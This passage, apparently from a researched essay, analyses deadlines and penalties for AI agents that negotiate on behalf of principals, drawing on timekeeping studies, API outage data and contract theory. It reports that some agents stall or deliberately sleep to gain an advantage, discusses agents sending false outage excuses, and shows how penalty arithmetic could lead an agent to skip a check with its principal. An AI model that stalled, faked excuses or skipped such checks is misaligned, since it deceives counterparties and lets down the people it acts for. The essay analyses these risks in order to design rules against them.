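| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Repeat the limit | 2.3 | 6.7 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | Repeat the limit | 19.0 | 16.3 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Estimate the time left | 43.3 | 55.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Estimate the time left | 1.7 | 35.7 | 23.7 |
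| GPT-5-mini | Estimate the time left | 16.3 | 14.3 | 35.3 |

The instruction to estimate the time helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest more than the countdown did, but it didn't help GPT-5-mini. When Sehgal and colleagues removed the simulated speaking time, GPT-5-mini made deals in 21% to 60% of negotiations with the instruction and 95% to 98% without it. Only the countdown helped all three models. A referee can easily add the time left to every message, and a stalling agent gains little from this because it could track the time itself.

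The experiment has several limitations. The countdown made a statistically significant difference for only five of the ten model set-ups. In a second, harder job negotiation, it raised the share of deals only from zero to between 3% and 5% at the longer limits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached a deal even with the countdown, so its results may reflect poor negotiation rather than poor timekeeping. Sehgal and colleagues didn't test people under the same limits.

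Newer agents still vary widely in how well they keep time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked agents to work on 222 tasks for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. When Fable had the shortest period for a task, it ran over in 79% of runs. An agent that misjudges a set working period may well misjudge a deadline too, though the two tasks differ. Good timekeeping also makes stalling easier. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, the agent appeared to finish its work and then deliberately slept.

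### Slow replies and outages in 2026

An agent's normal speed depends heavily on its model. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than the slightly better Gemini 2.5 Pro to help people in a live bargaining game. Flash took 10.55 seconds on average, while Pro took more than 40. Flash failed in only seven of 2,519 requests.

Hard decisions also take longer than easy ones. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) had models accept or reject simulated laboratory samples. Median response time rose from 2.8 seconds on the easiest decisions to 7.8 seconds on the hardest for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 1.3 to 10.2 seconds for Fable 5.1. In another test, with the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 and a deadline of 2.1 seconds, the late answers would have been worth about five times as much as those that arrived on time. The model had spent the longest reasoning about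 the decisions where reasoning helped most. Negotiators usually have more than two seconds, but a deadline that only an agent's slowest replies miss may still exclude its most valuable ones.

A busy server can make many agents late without any outage. Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on a single graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The share of reasoned answers that arrived within 45 seconds fell from 79.2% to 1.4%.

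Outages are less common but last much longer. The table shows the availability of Anthropic's and OpenAI's APIs, through which other programs use their models. The April figure for Claude comes from Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026), and the September figure for OpenAI from Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. The others come from the companies' status pages (Anthropic, 2026; OpenAI, 2026).

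| Service | Period ending | Availability | Equivalent downtime over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Late April 2026 | 99.05% | 20 hours |
| Claude API | 10 June 2026 | 99.17% | 18 hours |
| Claude API | 26 August 2026 | 99.46% | 12 hours |
| OpenAI APIs | March 2026 | 99.99% | 13 minutes |
| OpenAI APIs | Early September 2026 | 99.94% | 1.3 hours |

These are averages across many models and customers, and OpenAI warns that an individual customer's experience may differ.

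Several services can fail together. Notebookcheck reports that on 3 September 2026 one fault affected ChatGPT from 14:58 to 16:55 UTC and another affected several Claude models from 13:26 to 16:16. A principal that used one as a backup for the other could have lost both for 78 minutes. Grok failed that day too. The OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) also lists Gemini, although Notebookcheck found no official outage notice from Google. None of the companies had named a cause by the next day.

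Complaints about outages have also become more common. The network-testing company Ookla counted the days when an AI service drew more than ten times its usual number of user reports. Across four services, it found six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026).

An agent's tools can fail even when its model works. According to Anthropic's incident log, a fault at Microsoft caused tools for searching Microsoft 365 mail and calendars to return errors on many requests for nearly 25 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026. An agent that had to check its principal's calendar during that time could have been late for that reason alone.

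### What a penalty costs an innocent agent

Suppose stalling earns an agent $5 a minute. The referee allows 30 seconds for each reply without charge. After that, a late reply costs $3 plus $6 for each further minute, up to a maximum of $20. At four minutes, the referee ends the talks.

| Reply time | Gain from stalling | Charge | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | $2.50 | $0 | $2.50 |
| 90 seconds | $7.50 | $9 | −$1.50 |
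| 3 minutes | $15 | $18 | −$3 |
| Just under 4 minutes | $20 | $20 | About $0 |
| 6 minutes, if the talks continued | $30 | $20 | $10 |

The last row shows that, with the charge capped at $20, any wait longer than four minutes would be profitable without the cut-off. Ending the talks at that point costs the staller its $50 share of the deal.

The cap still leaves a small incentive to wait. An agent whose fault ends after three minutes and 20 seconds already owes the full $20, so it can hold its answer for almost 40 seconds more and gain about $3.30. A cap of $24 would prevent this, because the charge would keep rising until the cut-off.

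Now take an honest agent that answers 95% of offers within the free 30 seconds. Another 4% of its replies take 90 seconds, and 1% run into a long outage. Its expected cost per reply is

0.04 × 9 + 0.01 × 20 + 0.01 × 50 = 0.36 + 0.20 + 0.50 = $1.06.

Almost half of this comes from losing the deal rather than from the charge. The other party, though punctual, also loses an expected 50 cents per reply, because it loses its $50 share if the deal fails.

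An outage often lasts longer than a short negotiation, so an agent that sends five replies faces a risk closer to 1% for the whole negotiation than to 1% for each reply. Its expected cost is then about 5 × $0.36 + $0.70 = $2.50, or 5% of its share, compared with about $5.20 if outages struck each reply independently. An outage rate of 1% is also close to the worst of the Claude figures. At OpenAI's September rate of 0.06%, the outage part of the cost would fall from 70 cents to about 4 cents.

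A longer free period helps slow agents but also lets stallers gain more. If the first 90 seconds were free, the honest agent's slow replies would cost nothing, and its expected cost per reply would fall from $1.06 to $0.70. But a staller could gain $7.50 on every reply without paying, or $37.50 over five replies instead of $12.50. The charge would also have to start at $9 instead of $3, because otherwise an agent could make money by waiting almost four minutes.

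An automatic waiver, like those in spectrum auctions, is a better compromise. Suppose the free period stays at 30 seconds, but each agent can take up to 90 seconds once per negotiation without charge. An honest agent rarely has two slow replies out of five, so the expected cost of its slow replies falls from $1.80 to about 14 cents. A staller can gain $17.50 without paying, which is $5 more than with no waiver but $20 less than with the longer free period.

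An agent that is always slow gains little from one waiver and is in effect charged for its choice of model. If its model needs 40 seconds for every reply, the agent owes $4 for each of the four replies that the waiver doesn't cover, or $16 in total.

### The case for charging regardless of fault

In law, strict liability is a duty to pay for harm however careful one was. Under fault liability, people pay only if they were careless or caused the harm on purpose. A charge for delay that applies whatever the cause is a form of strict liability, and a rule that excuses blameless delay makes the charge depend on fault.

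Strict liability spares the referee an inquiry into the cause of a delay, and it also gives principals a reason to prevent delays. Suppose a second model provider would cut the honest agent's risk of a long outage from 1% to 0.2%, where the remaining risk comes from faults that hit both providers. Under strict liability, each avoided outage saves the agent $70, so the backup is worth 0.8% × $70 = 56 cents per reply. If the referee waived the charge during outages, the backup would be worth only 40 cents. If the referee also stopped the clock so that the deal survived, the backup would be worth nothing to the agent, and the other side would have to wait out every outage.

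Even the rule that ignores the cause of delay gives an agent too little incentive to buy a backup. Each lost deal destroys a surplus of $100, so a backup that cuts the risk of losing the deal by 0.8 percentage points is worth 80 cents to the two parties together, but only 56 cents to the agent that buys it.

Backups don't always help much. Barazandeh and colleagues tested a system that requested a quick answer and a reasoned one at the same time, and used the quick one if the reasoned one was late. It cost 1.78 times as much as requesting the reasoned answer alone. On average, it scored only 0.0077 more per decision than the better of the two single modes, on a scale where accepting a good sample was worth about 1. The gain was largest at the shortest deadlines.

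### The case for excuses

Charging agents for delays that aren't their fault can keep honest traders out of a market, and discouragement attacks exploit this. A seller that expected to make $2 from each negotiation before these charges wouldn't join a marketplace where they cost it $2.50 per negotiation.

The losses are also uneven over time, which the average doesn't show. A dealer with 100 open negotiations might expect about one to fail on a typical day. But if all its agents use the same provider, one outage can stop all 100 at once, costing $2,000 in charges and $5,000 in lost deals. A loss that a large company could absorb might force a small dealer to close.

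Delay charges that ignore the cause also fall more heavily on people with cheaper systems. In the laboratory tests, faster output from Opus 5.5 cost twice as much per token. A principal who can't afford the faster output keeps paying a charge that a richer one avoids, although neither is stalling.

Another objection is that charges for lateness encourage agents to skip checks. Suppose the buyer's agent estimates a 10% chance that the $350 printer won't work with its principal's computer and so will be worthless. Asking the principal would avoid an expected loss of $35 but take ten minutes. The agent would then owe $20 for lateness and lose the deal, which had a 90% chance of being worth $50, for a total expected cost of $65. An agent that weighed only these amounts would buy the printer without asking.

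A tight time limit can also push an agent towards the kind of quick answer that is most often wrong. On the hardest laboratory decisions, Opus 5.5 chose the best action 88% of the time, while Haiku and Sonnet, answering without reasoning, did so only 17% to 28% of the time.

Charging agents for delay regardless of fault makes most sense for risks that a principal can reduce, such as a slow model or an unreliable provider. It makes much less sense for an outage that takes down several providers at once, and it does harm when an agent is late because it was doing something its principal would want.

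### When evidence should count

In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) considers an employer who sees a worker's results but not the worker's effort, so a bad result may be due to laziness or bad luck. He proves that any further information about what the worker did, however imperfect, can make both sides better off if the contract uses it well. Economists call this the informativeness principle. The penalty should grow with how strongly the evidence suggests that the worker didn't do what was agreed.

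Under this principle, the test for an excuse is whether the evidence for it is more common among innocent agents than among stallers. Suppose the referee can check for outages itself, and finds one in 80% of the cases where an honest agent incurs the full $20 charge but, by coincidence, in only 1% of the cases where an agent stalls. If the referee waived the charge during outages and raised it to $20.20 at other times, a staller would still expect to pay 0.99 × $20.20 ≈ $20, but the honest agent's expected charge would fall from $20 to 0.2 × $20.20 = $4.04.

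Saying "my provider is down" without evidence fails this test, because a staller can send that message as easily as an honest agent can. The principle therefore supports only some excuses.

Comparing agents with one another can also help show whether a delay was an agent's fault. An article on the Nobel Prize (2018) website explains that tying a manager's pay only to the firm's own share price rewards good luck and punishes bad luck, because the price also depends on the wider economy. Share prices at similar firms help to separate the manager's performance from luck. A marketplace could similarly compare agents that use the same provider. If 5% of replies are normally late and 36 of the 40 agents using one provider suddenly stop replying, the provider is almost certainly at fault. A single agent stalling on purpose couldn't cause that pattern, though it could stall during a real outage without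 being noticed.

Holmström's result depends on the worker disliking risk, because a worker who cared only about average pay would need no protection from bad luck. Excuses therefore matter little to a large dealer whose faults are small and scattered, and much more to a buyer who trades once or a small dealer who could lose everything in one outage. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Bengt Holmström and the Black Box of the Firm* adds that better information lowers the extra pay people demand to accept a risky contract. In a marketplace, that would mean fewer honest traders stay away.

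Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2017) show that an informative signal may have no value if limits on payments prevent the contract from responding to it. For example, if the deposit is only $20, the referee can't collect $20.20, even with good evidence that the agent was at fault. Evidence of innocence can still help, because the referee can always charge less.

Holmström also used his model to explain why accident insurance has deductibles, the part of a loss that the customer pays. If customers can make accidents less likely by taking care, full cover would remove their reason to do so. Similarly, the referee could waive $16 of the $20 charge during an outage and keep $4, so that a reliable provider or a backup still saves the agent's principal money.

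### How cheaply a staller could fake an excuse

| Evidence | What a staller would have to do | Cost to the staller |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report of a fault | Write a sentence | Almost nothing |
| Signed tool log | Use a tool it controls, or choose a slow one | Low, unless an independent operator signs the log |
| Public outage record | Wait for a real outage at its provider | High, because it can't choose the time |
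| Review over many negotiations | Be late just as often when waiting doesn't pay | High for a regular trader, but the review can't catch an agent that trades once |

If the referee accepts an agent's own report as evidence, it has to be very good at spotting lies. A three-minute stall brings the agent $15 and costs it $18 unless the delay is excused, so stalling becomes profitable if the referee believes more than one false report in six.

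In a signed tool log, the operator of a tool, such as a price database, certifies when a request came in and when the answer went out. A stalling agent can't alter the signed log, but it can send its request late. If the offer arrived at 11:40 and the request went out at 11:43, the log should excuse only the time after 11:43. The log also covers only one part of the system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla*, a failed prompt can stem from the application, the cloud service, the login system or the network, among other causes. An honest agent may not know which of them failed, let alone have a signed record of the failure.

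Public outage records are hard to forge, but providers write them. Nordic APIs' *API Reliability Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies decide which incidents to publish and how serious to call them. The records can also appear late. On 3 September, user complaints rose before the official notices appeared, so a referee that had to decide within four minutes might have found no notice.

Accepting any published incident as an excuse would be far too generous, because it would cover delays that the incident did not cause. Anthropic's log for November 2026 lists a failure of the Microsoft 365 tools, followed by a problem with signing in through Apple on the Claude iPhone app. Together they cover about 91 of the 98 hours from the afternoon of 12 November to the evening of 16 November, but neither would have stopped an agent from comparing two printer prices. Each agent should therefore declare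 its provider and tools before the talks start, and the referee should accept only incidents that affect them. If the declared provider is down 0.5% of the time, an agent that wants to stall will rarely be able to use this excuse.

A reviewer can compare a dealer's late replies over many negotiations with the number expected by chance. If 5% of honest replies are late, an honest dealer that sends 1,000 replies should have about 50 late ones and would seldom have more than 64. A dealer with 80 late replies would stand out, but ten deliberate delays among the 1,000 replies probably wouldn't be noticed. Five late replies out of 50 could easily be bad luck. The reviewer also has to count an outage as one event, because it may delay dozens of replies at once.

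A marketplace can learn more about why an agent is late from the timing of its late replies than from their number. Suppose a dealer is late with 12% of its replies when prices are moving quickly and 2% when they are steady. Stalling to watch the market produces that pattern, whereas outages don't. To hide the stalling, the dealer would also have to be late when delay is unprofitable, and pay the charge each time. The pattern still isn't proof, because offers may take longer to evaluate when prices are moving. A marketplace might therefore respond with a mild measure, such as the throttling that advertising exchanges use.

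### Excuses that don't make stalling pay

The referee can take the charge at once and judge the excuse days later, when outage records are complete, refunding the charge if the excuse holds up. This keeps the negotiation as quick as under a cause-blind rule, but a refund can't restore a lost deal. In the earlier example, a refund could return at most 56 cents of the expected cost of $1.06.

Saving the deal requires a pause, but a staller would want one too. The referee can make a pause less attractive by cancelling the other side's offer when the pause begins. If the buyer's agent asks for a night to consult its principal, the seller's offer of 350 lapses, so the buyer can't hold it while watching prices in other shops. In the morning, the seller's agent can offer 350 again or ask for more.

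The buyer might still use the pause to wear down a seller that pays $10 a day for storage. To prevent this, the protocol can make the party that asks for the pause pay for the other side's storage during it. A 12-hour pause would then cost the buyer $5, whether or not its principal was really asleep. That is far less than the buyer would lose if the deal fell through, and the seller is no worse off for waiting. The storage rate would have to be recorded before the talks began, because a seller that could name it afterwards would have an incentive to exaggerate it.
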